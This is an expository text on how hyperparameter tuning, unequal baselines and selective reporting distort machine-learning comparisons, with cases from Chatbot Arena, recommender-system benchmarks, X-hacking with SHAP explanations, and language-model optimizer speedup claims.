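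Sivaprasad and colleagues count the search distribution as part of the optimizer, and they kept each optimizer's distribution the same across all their tasks. They simulated searches of different lengths by resampling from a large pool of runs. To summarize the results, they divided each optimizer's expected score by the best optimizer's score on the same task, then averaged these ratios across tasks.

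The paper's recommended choice, Adam with only its learning rate tuned, stayed close to the best at every budget. The SGD variants were about 20% behind in short searches and 10% behind in long ones. Adam with all its hyperparameters tuned also started behind, but ended within 2 to 3% of the best. Tuning fewer hyperparameters gave better average results on all the classification tasks up to a budget of 16 trials. Beyond that, tuning more helped on some tasks.

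The paper describes its protocol as "entirely free of arbitrary human choices" apart from the search distributions, but those distributions cover most of what could change the ranking. To set them, the researchers ran a wide search on the benchmark's tasks and kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result. They then compared the optimizers mostly on those same tasks, and did not count the compute used in the first search. For Adam, they drew $\epsilon$ from values between $10^{-8}$ and 1, independently of the learning rate. Very few trials would have combined a large $\epsilon$ with the high learning rate it needs, so this comparison was unlikely to find the settings that reversed the CIFAR-10 result.

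A curve from random search also describes only people who search at random. Xiong and colleagues prefer Hyperband, which stops poor trials early. To support this choice, they asked people to find the best of ten learning rates for SGD on CIFAR-10, letting them pause or abandon a run at any time. Hyperband matched the participants' progress better than random search did. But the learning rates ranged from $10^{-8}$ to 10, so many of them must have been obviously hopeless, and a narrower list would have given early stopping less of an advantage.

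### When more search picks a worse model

Tuning curves usually show validation scores. The best validation score can't get worse as a search continues, but the test score of the chosen model can. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), call this overtuning. They measure it as the test error of the final chosen setting minus the lowest test error among all settings that had the best validation score at some point in the search.

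They also divide this by the largest improvement over the first setting tried. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final one has 16%. The search lost one of the five percentage points it had gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. If the final leader had 21%, the value would be 1.2, and stopping after the first trial would have given a lower test error.

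Schneider and colleagues calculated this for searches from seven published collections of results:

| Relative overtuning | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| None | about 60% |
| Less than 0.1, including none | about 70% |
| More than 1 (worse than the first setting) | about 10% |

These shares leave out the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the first setting's test score by at least 0.001, because dividing by an improvement near zero gives meaningless results. Severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all searches, plus an unknown number of those left out, some of which may have only replaced a good first setting with a worse one. However, the researchers estimated test error from a finite test set, and picking the lowest of several noisy estimates makes the earlier leaders look a little better than they were, which probably exaggerates mild overtuning.

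The frequencies also differed greatly between collections. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half the searches had some and more than 15% had severe overtuning. The group studied one of those two more closely, using 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each on small datasets. The odds of overtuning rose as a search went on and then leveled off. They were roughly half as high with 5,000 training examples as with 500, and about 40% lower with repeated cross-validation, which averages the validation score over many splits of the data.

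Overtuning weakens the asymmetry between small and large budgets. If a method wins after a short search, more trials can't lower its best validation score, but they could lead the researcher to choose a model with a worse test score. The risk was small for most searches in this study, and it mainly affects people with little validation data.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also test many versions of a whole AI system and report the best one. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical method called Bradley-Terry turns the votes into scores, scaled so that a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

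Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested several private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the version they released. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 including the site's separate leaderboard for vision models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

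The paper gives two different estimates of the advantage. According to a summary, testing 10 variants raises the expected best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but according to the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, the first estimate implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so they can't both describe the same simulation.

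In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the estimate, saying that the size of the simulated effect came entirely from a spread the researchers had picked arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection and puts the real effect at about a tenth of the claimed one. LMArena calculates that choosing the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes adds around 11 points, which would raise the expected share of wins from 50% to less than 52%.

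The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. LMArena's figure is for identical models, where the winner is the one with the luckiest votes. Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the best one gives a company a better model as well as a higher score. LMArena says helping companies find their best model is good, but the ranking still favors whoever tested more variants.

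Singh and colleagues tested both situations on the live site. They submitted the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, and a gap of 17 points is indeed unremarkable when each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. But the same uncertainty lets a developer get a higher score by testing many models and reporting only the best. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would on average score a little over 20 points too high. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. That gap is about twice its standard error, so some of it probably reflects a real difference in quality.

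LMArena also rejected the charge of favoritism. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any company test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some organizations knew about private testing. Both accounts could be true, because some organizations may not have known what the public policy allowed.

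Private testing also gave companies the prompts that users typed, which they could train on. Fresh votes would not remove this advantage. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

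The researchers asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena instead promised to state explicitly that everyone may test multiple variants. It also said that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. New votes dilute the luck in a score, but if the old votes still count, adding 2,000 to an earlier 3,000 leaves about 60% of that luck. The rule would have covered Meta's 27 variants but not Google's 10. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, LMArena counts more than 300 pre-release tests and just over 400 public models.

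## Recommender models: every method wins when only it is tuned

A company can raise its own score by testing dozens of private variants, and a researcher can gain a similar advantage by leaving competing models untuned. *Everyone's a Winner! On Hyperparameter Tuning of Recommendation Models* (Shehzad and Jannach, 2023) demonstrates this clearly for recommender systems, which choose films, songs or products for each user based on what people liked before. The paper compares seven recent deep-learning recommenders and shows that any of them comes first if a researcher tunes only that one.

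### Seven winners from one set of scores

To score a recommender, researchers hide some of the items that each user liked, then check where those items appear in the model's top ten. The metric here, nDCG@10, gives more credit for hits near the top:

$$\text{nDCG@10} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the item at rank $i$ is hidden and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ is the highest total any list could get for that user. For a user with two hidden items, a list that ranks them 1st and 4th scores 0.88, and a list that ranks them 3rd and 10th scores 0.48.

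The three datasets were MovieLens-1M (film ratings), Amazon Digital Music (music ratings) and Epinions (which members of a social network trust each other). To tune each model, Shehzad and Jannach ran 10 to 50 trials, with fewer for the slow models. Their search method used earlier trials to choose the next. They took the hyperparameter ranges from the original papers where they could, and otherwise used common ones, such as learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01.

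For the untuned versions, they picked one value per hyperparameter by hand from the same ranges, though they call these values random. They argue that baseline settings in many papers are about as arbitrary, since those settings may be carried over from another dataset or from published code.

Each cell below gives the tuned score of the favored model, followed by the best untuned score among its six rivals.

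| Favored model | MovieLens-1M | Digital Music | Epinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mult-DAE | 0.300 / 0.037 | 0.048 / 0.002 | 0.146 / 0.005 |
| Mult-VAE | 0.294 / 0.071 | 0.054 / 0.003 | 0.149 / 0.015 |
| GMF | 0.280 / 0.071 | 0.051 / 0.003 | 0.128 / 0.015 |
| NeuMF | 0.277 / 0.071 | 0.056 / 0.003 | 0.118 / 0.015 |
| ONCF | 0.225 / 0.071 | 0.009 / 0.003 | 0.077 / 0.015 |
| ConvMF | 0.160 / 0.071 | 0.011 / 0.003 | 0.043 / 0.015 |
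| NGCF | 0.100 / 0.071 | 0.008 / 0.003 | 0.031 / 0.015 |

When only one model is tuned, it wins all 21 comparisons. NGCF scores lowest on every dataset when all the models are tuned, but a paper that tuned only NGCF could report a 41% lead on the film dataset and more than double any rival's score on the other two. Seven papers could each report a different winner from the same 42 scores without inventing any numbers.

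### How bad the untuned baselines were

These gaps are probably larger than ordinary neglect of tuning would produce. Shehzad and Jannach also ran MostPop, which recommends the most popular items to everyone. It scored 0.162, 0.013 and 0.045 on the three datasets, at least twice as high as any untuned model. A reviewer who saw six neural networks score so far below a popularity list should suspect that something was wrong with the networks.

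MostPop also beat the tuned versions of ConvMF and NGCF on all three datasets, so a paper could present either as the winner only by leaving MostPop out. There would be even more reason to leave out EASE, a simple linear model with one hyperparameter. When tuned, it beats all seven neural models on every dataset, and with an arbitrary setting it still ranks around the middle of the tuned ones. To make a weak model win, a researcher therefore has to choose rivals that do badly without tuning. Shehzad and Jannach suspect that reviewers wouldn't object to a list of only recent neural models.

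Leaving a model at its software defaults also puts it at a disadvantage, but a smaller one. Berling, Svahn and Said (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Defaults in Recommender System Evaluation*, compared default and tuned settings for six models in RecBole, a popular software library. On MovieLens-1M, tuning raised NeuMF from 0.187 to 0.227 and Mult-VAE from 0.240 to 0.252. In Shehzad and Jannach's experiment, NeuMF had gone from 0.021 to 0.277 and Mult-VAE from 0.006 to 0.294.

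With RecBole's defaults, tuning only the weaker model reverses the order in just one of the 15 possible pairs among the six models. A tuned Mult-VAE (0.252) beats a default SGL (0.249) but loses to a tuned SGL (0.256). MovieLens-1M is such a common benchmark that the defaults may already suit it, and they could do worse on other datasets. Still, being able to make any of seven models win looks like an extreme case, and an author who merely runs baselines at their defaults is more likely to change the result of a close comparison.

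### What papers disclose about their baselines

Shehzad and Jannach also read 21 papers from five leading conferences in 2022 that reported better recommendation algorithms. Only two gave the search ranges, the procedure and the final settings for every method and dataset. Six papers gave no information on the baselines. For the baselines, seven listed some values without saying how they had found them, four relied on software defaults or values from the original papers, and four gave a single set of values for several datasets. Some papers belong to more than one of these groups. Ten papers linked to working code, but none of them included code for the baselines or for the tuning.

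One paper gave every model the same embedding size (the length of the list of numbers that describes each user or item) "for fair comparison". Shehzad and Jannach object that embedding size is also a hyperparameter, and that a single size can favor whichever model it suits.

Shehzad and Jannach stress that a paper can report little about tuning without having done little of it, and they admit to the same reporting habit in their own earlier papers. Reporting has not improved much since. *We share our code online* (Shehzad, Breuer and colleagues, 2025) checked 65 papers that a top conference had published over three years. About two thirds shared the new model's code and eight shared the baselines' code, but none explained how the baselines' hyperparameters were chosen. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviewed 50 papers from a conference track devoted to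 reproducibility and found that even some of these relied on software defaults or omitted the tuning details.

### Five years of weak baselines on film ratings

Researchers across a whole field can run their baselines badly without intending to. In *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) reran old methods on MovieLens 10M, a set of film ratings that researchers had used for five years to test new algorithms. The task was to predict each rating, scored by root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

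The baselines were mostly forms of matrix factorization, which describes each user and each film by a list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. Earlier papers had reported an error of 0.8197 for a Bayesian version, one of the worst scores on the benchmark. Rendle and colleagues got 0.7633 from the same method, compared with 0.7634 for the best published result from any new method. When they added information about time and viewing history, mostly with techniques about a decade old, the error fell to 0.7485.

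The published scores already gave reason to distrust the baselines. RSVD and Biased MF are essentially the same method, yet papers reported errors of 0.8256 for RSVD and 0.803 for Biased MF. That gap is larger than the total improvement reported for new methods between 2013 and 2017, from 0.7815 to 0.7634. One paper listed a standard deviation of only 0.0004 for the Bayesian baseline, but the better setup lowered its error by about 140 times that amount.

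Rendle and colleagues also retuned only one side. They compared their own runs of the old methods with published numbers for the new ones, and they say the new ones might also improve with more care. Their rerun therefore removes the evidence that the new methods were better, but doesn't show that the old ones are better. Their comparison is still fairer than the earlier ones, because the inventors of the new methods had run those methods themselves.

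Most of the earlier papers presumably included a hyperparameter search, since that is common practice. Rendle and colleagues suspect that the searches covered incomplete ranges and left out some important choices, such as whether to center the ratings first, shuffle the training data or stop training early. Someone experienced with a method makes these choices without thinking them worth reporting.

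Teams in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, got credit for a low error no matter how they achieved it, so they kept rerunning the same simple method. Published errors for plain matrix factorization on the contest's public leaderboard fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985. That drop is slightly larger than the one the leading teams achieved with all their methods combined between the 2007 and 2008 progress prizes. Academic authors have less reason to do this work, because a better run of an old method seldom counts as a publishable result.

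### Hand tuning an old method

Rendle, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks*, found the same problem where the task is to rank items. iALS is matrix factorization for data that show what people chose but not what they disliked. It minimizes

$$\sum_{(u,i)\in S} (\hat y_{ui} - 1)^2 \;+\; \alpha_0 \sum_{u,i} \hat y_{ui}^2 \;+\; \lambda\left(\|W\|^2 + \|H\|^2\right),$$

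where $\hat y_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$, $S$ is the set of observed choices, and $W$ and $H$ hold the lists of numbers for users and items. The first term pulls predictions for observed choices toward 1, the second pulls all predictions toward 0, and the third penalizes large entries. If $\alpha_0$ is zero, the model can predict 1 for everything. If it is huge, the model predicts 0 for everything. Good recommendations depend on balancing the three terms.

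Several groups had reported poor scores for iALS, and one had reproduced them in a reproducibility study. The table compares the best earlier scores with the scores after retuning. Recall@20 is roughly the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20. Hit rate is the share of users whose single hidden item ranks in the top ten among 101 candidates.

| Benchmark | Metric | iALS, earlier | iALS, retuned | Best other method |
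|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million Song Data | Recall@20 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 0.333 (EASE) |
| MovieLens 20M | Recall@20 | 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.414 (RecVAE) |
| MovieLens 1M | Hit rate | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.730 (NeuMF) |
| Pinterest | Hit rate | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.890 (SGD-MF) |

Earlier groups had used automated search, but Rendle and colleagues tuned by hand. They advise starting with a medium embedding size, about 128, and trying values of $\alpha_0$ and $\lambda$ that are each about a third of the last. They then recommend plotting the scores, widening any range where the curve has not peaked, and doubling the embedding size until the scores stop improving. They ended at 8,192 on Million Song Data. The larger size explains only part of the gain, because iALS already beat its earlier score with the same weights and an embedding size of 256.

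The search ranges might account for the whole gain, because the paper doesn't compare hand tuning with an automated search over the same ranges. It therefore doesn't show that people search better than programs. The tuners were also unusually expert, and included Koren, who co-invented iALS in 2008. Rendle and colleagues note that inventors had produced most of the high scores in their tables for the first two benchmarks.

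### Searches that stop without telling the user

A researcher can also set up a wide search and unknowingly run a narrow one, which is Berling and colleagues' main finding about RecBole. They took the search ranges from its documentation and ran a full grid search, random search, and Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next trial. They ran the last two twice for each model. By default, RecBole stops random search and Bayesian optimization after ten trials without improvement, a rule that its main documentation doesn't mention. On the models with large search spaces, these two searches typically ended after 10 to 12 trials.

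| Model | Settings in the space | Default | Full grid | Four early-stopped searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuMF | 60 | 0.1870 | 0.2266 | 0.2199 to 0.2266 |
| RecVAE | 45 | 0.2625 | 0.2633 | 0.2598 to 0.2625 |
| SGL | 100 | 0.2489 | 0.2555 | 0.2554 to 0.2555 |

Three of the four searches for RecVAE ended with a lower score than the default. The largest loss was 3%, for NeuMF, and none of the losses changed the order of the six models. The rule still leads to unequal tuning, because it lets a search finish when a model has five possible settings but cuts it off at about a tenth of the space when a model has 100. An author who didn't know about the rule would describe both models as tuned over their full ranges.

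Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, found a similar restriction in SSLRec, the software behind a benchmark for recommending AI models and datasets. The benchmark's grids listed several learning rates, but the tuning code never applied them, so every trial used the default rate. This seems to have done little harm. When Podstawski tried other rates on two of the strongest methods, the default remained best for one, and the other's Recall@10 rose only from 0.1604 to 0.1619.

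A different fault in SSLRec had a much larger effect. Its version of the KGIN method failed to train the embeddings on a graphics card and scored 0.0004, no better than random guessing, while the original code scored 0.1169 on the same data. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025), a critique of the field's methods, reports that three common software packages can give significantly different results for the same algorithm even with matching configurations.

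### What a fair comparison costs

Shehzad and Jannach acknowledge that carefully tuning every baseline can take weeks, and some authors can't afford it. But a reasonable minimum is cheap on small datasets. *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a set of guidelines for evaluating recommenders, advises at least 40 trials per search with Bayesian optimization. Berling and colleagues ran their full grids, 240 settings across six models, in 24.6 hours on one graphics card. At the same speeds, 40 trials for each of the four neural models, plus the full grids for the two simple ones, would take about 15 hours. That would cost roughly ten dollars per dataset at the average hourly rate that Bell and colleagues paid for their multiverse experiments.

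The objection is stronger for large models. The final iALS model for Million Song Data takes almost 11 hours to train, so 40 trials at full size would take 18 days. With an embedding size of 1,024, each trial takes 24 minutes, so 40 take 16 hours. A researcher could do most of the search at that size and finish with a few full-size trials, since the best $\lambda$ can change with the embedding size. In either case, the researcher has to keep some of the budget for widening any range that proves too narrow.

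Some strong baselines take almost no time to tune. Berling and colleagues searched the full grid for EASE in one minute, and EASE had the highest score of their six models. On the benchmark that Podstawski audited, EASE reached a Recall@10 of 0.1684 after a search over just three values of its hyperparameter, compared with 0.1578 for the best of the eleven published methods.

An author with very little computing time should use it to tune the baselines first, because a win is more convincing when the winning method was tuned less. Giving every method the same few trials is also honest, if the author claims an advantage only at that number of trials.

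If the baselines run at default or published settings, the author can claim only that the tuned new method beats the baselines at those settings on the datasets tested. That helps an engineer whose current system runs on the defaults, but it leaves open which method is better. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019) criticizes many papers for claiming to improve on the state of the art without limiting the claim to the conditions they tested. For NGCF, a properly limited claim would be that it scored 0.100 on MovieLens-1M after tuning, while Mult-DAE scored 0.071 at settings picked by hand.

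## Automated model search aimed at a chosen explanation

Tuning every recommender properly would have removed most of the freedom to choose a winner, because the conclusion was about which model scores highest. Researchers also draw conclusions about why a model predicts what it does. A medical paper might report that its model predicts less heart disease for taller patients, and readers may take that as a finding about the disease. Many models with almost the same accuracy can support different explanations, so a researcher who tunes every model well can still choose which explanation to report.

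In *X Hacking*, Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2024) coined the term X-hacking for selecting a model for its explanation. They named it after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. The paper shows how to X-hack with AutoML, software that searches over model types and data preparation methods as well as ordinary hyperparameters. It presents no evidence that anyone has done this in published research.

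### Dividing a prediction among its features

The explanations in their experiments are SHAP values, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the input features. To find a feature's share, imagine revealing the person's features one at a time, and note how much the expected prediction changes when this feature appears. The share is the average change over all possible orders:

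$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features that leave out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The shares always add up to the whole difference. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times how far the feature is above or below its average, so a feature with a weight of 3 that is 10 above average contributes +30.

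A feature's overall importance is usually the average of its SHAP values over many people, ignoring their signs. To measure the direction of its effect on the prediction, Sharma and colleagues plotted the SHAP values against the feature's values, fitted a straight line and took the slope.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose expected error is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of a reference model's:

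$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{ref}}) + \epsilon\}.$$

The name refers to Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues makes it easy to calculate how far two such models can disagree. A hidden quantity $f_0$ produces two features, $f_1 = 10f_0 + n_1$ and $f_2 = 20f_0 + n_2$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are random noise. The target is $3f_1 + 4f_2$, plus a trace of noise. If $n_1$ and $n_2$ are zero, $f_2$ is always twice $f_1$, and a linear model predicts equally well with any weights that satisfy $w_1 + 2w_2 = 11$. Take a case in which $f_1$ is 10 above its average and $f_2$ is 20 above:

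| Model | SHAP value of $f_1$ | SHAP value of $f_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3f_1 + 4f_2$ | +30 | +80 | +110 |
| $-f_1 + 6f_2$ | −10 | +120 | +110 |

The models make the same prediction for every case, but $f_1$ raises it in one and lowers it in the other.

When the features are noisy, changing the explanation makes the model less accurate. The two models' predictions now differ by $4n_1 - 2n_2$. If each noise term has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is tiny compared with the target's spread of about 159. If each has a standard deviation of 10, the figure rises to about 45, more than a quarter of the target's spread, and a reviewer would probably notice the worse model. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. They lost less accuracy by changing a feature's explanation when its information overlapped more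 with other features.

The table depends on a shortcut that software uses to calculate SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ so that it includes whatever the known features reveal about the unknown ones. By that definition, each feature would get +55 in both models, because each feature determines the other. The exact calculation is difficult, so common SHAP software, including the routine that Sharma and colleagues used, treats the features as independent. When two models make identical predictions, any difference between their SHAP values comes entirely from this approximation.

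Using the exact definition would not remove the problem, because equally accurate models can also make different predictions. Suppose the outcome is the majority result of three fair coin tosses. A model that uses only the first toss and a model that uses only the second are each right 75% of the time, but their explanations give all the credit to different tosses. Sharma and colleagues write that nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing accuracy if the features are completely independent. That is roughly right for models that are as accurate as possible, but the coin tosses are independent, and anyone who accepts 75% accuracy can still choose the explanation.

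### Picking a model after an ordinary search

The easier form of X-hacking needs no special software. Sharma and colleagues took 23 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and between 4 and 1,776 features. Their baseline for each dataset was a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, with default settings. They then ran the AutoML package auto-sklearn, which optimized only for accuracy, for one hour per dataset and at most 100 seconds per model. Afterwards, they calculated SHAP values for the models on 100 test cases and looked for a model that was more accurate than the baseline and had a different explanation.

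The goal was to find a more accurate model that ranked the default random forest's most important feature outside its top three. On about a third of the datasets, the search found no such model. On about another third, almost every more accurate model ranked the feature that low, so it is hard to call choosing one a manipulation. An honest researcher who kept the most accurate model would probably have reached the same conclusion, and the default random forest was the unusual one. On the remaining datasets, some of the more accurate models kept the feature near the top and others didn't, so a dishonest researcher could pick whichever gave the desired explanation.

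One of the datasets concerns heart disease, and height was among the more important features in its random forest. The top three features kept almost the same importance across the more accurate models, so an analyst would have struggled to make the leading feature look irrelevant. The direction of height's effect was much easier to change. In the random forest and some other models, the fitted line for height was flat or rising, so greater height either made no difference to the predicted risk or raised it. The line fell in several models that were more accurate than the random forest. An analyst could publish one of those and report that tall people have less heart disease, without mentioning the other models.

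Height plausibly overlaps with sex and weight, so this may be a milder version of what happened with $f_1$ and $f_2$. The sign of a slope is also an easy test to pass, because the slope of a line fitted to 100 people can change from slightly positive to slightly negative without meaning much. A published plot of the falling line would still look like a finding.

The researchers considered only models at least as accurate as the default random forest, but they don't report how much less accurate the selected models were than the best one the search found. Untuned recommenders often scored far below tuned ones, and an untuned random forest may also be a weak baseline. The results therefore show that an analyst can change the explanation and still match or beat a common baseline, but not how much the analyst could change it by choosing only among the most accurate models.

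*CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) compares two Rashomon sets on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records. One contains models of several types whose validation error was within 5% of the best, and the other contains only decision trees. Among the trees, the importance of two features ranged from none to the highest of any feature. Both are yes-or-no features derived from a person's number of prior offences, so they share a lot of information. For one of them, most trees gave a value near one extreme or the other, while most models in the mixed set gave it 25% to 60% of the top feature's importance. This suggests that an analyst can change the explanation just by choosing the type of model, and few reviewers would object to a decision tree.

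### Searching for the explanation directly

If an ordinary search doesn't produce the wanted explanation, an analyst can make the explanation part of what the search optimizes. Sharma and colleagues propose giving each model $m$ the score

$$Q(m) = \text{accuracy}(m) - \lambda\, s\, X(m) - \mu\,\text{obv}(m).$$

$X(m)$ is the SHAP value, or a summary of SHAP values, for the targeted feature. The sign $s$ is +1 if that value is positive in the most accurate model and −1 if it is negative, so the objective rewards moving the value in the opposite direction. The last term, obv, measures how suspicious the model would look to a reviewer. The analyst sets $\lambda$ and $\mu$ to decide how much each goal counts.

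The paper suggests a starting value for $\lambda$ using an example in which the best model has an accuracy of 0.9, the baseline has 0.7 and the feature's SHAP value is +1. Dividing the difference in accuracy by the SHAP value gives $\lambda = 0.2$. The table uses this value to score three invented models and leaves out the suspicion term.

| Model | Accuracy | SHAP value | Score $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
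| Most accurate | 0.90 | +1 | 0.70 |
| Feature has no effect | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Feature's effect reversed | 0.75 | −1 | 0.95 |

The search selects the last model, although its accuracy is 15 percentage points lower. The model still beats the baseline, so the analyst can defend it in a paper.

A program that handles several objectives at once can explore this trade-off without fixing $\lambda$ in advance. Sharma and colleagues built one from three existing packages. It covered 15 types of classifier and ran for 12 hours per dataset on up to 292 processors, with a limit of one hour per model. They targeted the four most important features in each dataset's random forest, for a total of 92. For each feature, they recorded the lowest importance found so far among models that matched or beat the baseline.

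For 20 of the 92 features, they found no model they considered defensible and called those features robust. A longer or wider search might have found one. For the other 72, the fall in importance is not always large enough to change a paper's conclusions, so 72 out of 92 (78%) is not the search's success rate.

In every earlier case, people steered the conclusion by choosing the search settings or which runs to report. Here the analyst specifies the conclusion, and a program searches for a model that supports it. The analyst doesn't need to know which hyperparameters matter, whereas the reversal on CIFAR-10 required someone to work out what a large $\epsilon$ does to Adam.

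### Why the selected model passes review

A reviewer who receives only the final model will find nothing wrong with it, because its reported accuracy on the test data is real and anyone who reruns the code with the same seed will get the same SHAP values. Sharma and colleagues call the practice lying by omission, although, like uneven tuning, it can happen without intent to deceive.

Tests for falsified explanations don't detect X-hacking either. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) describes AXE, a metric that can detect "fairwashing", where someone alters an explanation to hide a biased model's behavior. An X-hacked explanation describes its model as faithfully as any other SHAP explanation does, and the evidence of selection is in the models the analyst rejected.

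High accuracy doesn't prevent an analyst from choosing a model for its explanation, and more tuning may make this easier. A longer search can produce more models near the top score, which gives the analyst more explanations to choose from. By contrast, when two methods are compared, searching well for both leaves less room to choose the winner, because each method gets close to its best score.

### Looking for the models that the analyst left out

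Sharma and colleagues suggest that a reviewer with the raw data run a new AutoML search and plot the explanations of all the acceptable models as a histogram. Like the hypothetical demon, the reviewer would be looking for a search that leads to a different conclusion. A published value far out in a tail of the histogram would be consistent with X-hacking.

This test works best against rare explanations, but an analyst doesn't need a rare one. Suppose 10% of acceptable models have a falling line for height. An analyst who trains 50 acceptable models independently has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one falling line. Three quarters of the falling lines would lie outside the lowest 2.5% of the histogram, so a test with that conventional cutoff would usually miss the selection. A reviewer can learn more from the histogram by checking whether acceptable models support both conclusions than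 by looking at the tails. If the models support both, the paper's claim is too strong, whether or not anyone cheated.

They also propose comparing the analyst's code with the description in the paper and with normal practice in the field. Software could represent each analysis as a graph of steps and count the changes needed to turn one into another. A reviewer can do this with a single model if the code is available. The comparison would reveal a strange combination of steps or a false description, but not a model built entirely from standard steps. The analyst could also use the same measure of strangeness as the suspicion term in $Q$, so that the search avoids models the reviewer would flag.

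Other researchers propose that authors report explanations for the whole set of good models, called the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest reliance on a feature across this set. An author who reported this range couldn't hide the alternatives within a model class, but would still choose the class and the tolerance for counting a model as good. Ewald and colleagues' results show how much the choice of class can matter. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable.

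In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) take every model whose error is within 5% of the best and average the curves that show how each model's predictions change with one feature. They then measure how much of the best model's curve lies inside a confidence interval around that average. The share was less than 70% on 15 of the 29 datasets with more than one such model. This suggests that even an honestly chosen best model can give an unusual explanation, but the measure exaggerates the problem because the interval describes the average of the models. It tends to narrow as the number of models grows, even if their curves differ as much as before.

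Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measure how exposed a set of models is to X-hacking. For each feature, they find the share of near-best models that rank it among the top $k$, and then subtract the largest share from 1. On 28 datasets, the AutoML package AutoGluon usually scored close to 0 at small tolerances, while another package, H2O, scored higher. Part of the gap may arise because they had to limit H2O to 20 models and calculated importance differently for some of them. A score of 0 means only that all the near-best models have one top-$k$ feature in common. The paper interprets it as meaning that no manipulation is possible, but the models could still differ on every other feature, or on whether height raises or lowers the risk.

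All three methods need the data and many trained models, so a reader who has only the published model can't use them. A reader who also has the data, but little computing time, can check how well the other features predict the one that the paper emphasizes. If they predict it closely, another model could probably have given that feature a different role with little loss of accuracy, though this doesn't show that anyone selected the model.

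## Language-model optimizers: unequal tuning and independent retests

Weak baselines have also exaggerated progress in training language models. Since 2023, researchers have introduced many optimizers that they said train these models faster than AdamW, the standard choice. They reported speedups of 1.4x for Soap, 2x for Sophia, MARS and Muon, and 3x for Dion. As in the earlier dispute over Adam and SGD, the results depend heavily on which settings researchers try for each optimizer.

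"Faster" here usually means that the model needs less training text. Researchers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measure a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. If $D(L)$ is the number of tokens an optimizer needs to reach loss $L$, then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{D_{\text{AdamW}}(L)}{D_{\text{new}}(L)}.$$

If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to reach a loss that the new optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

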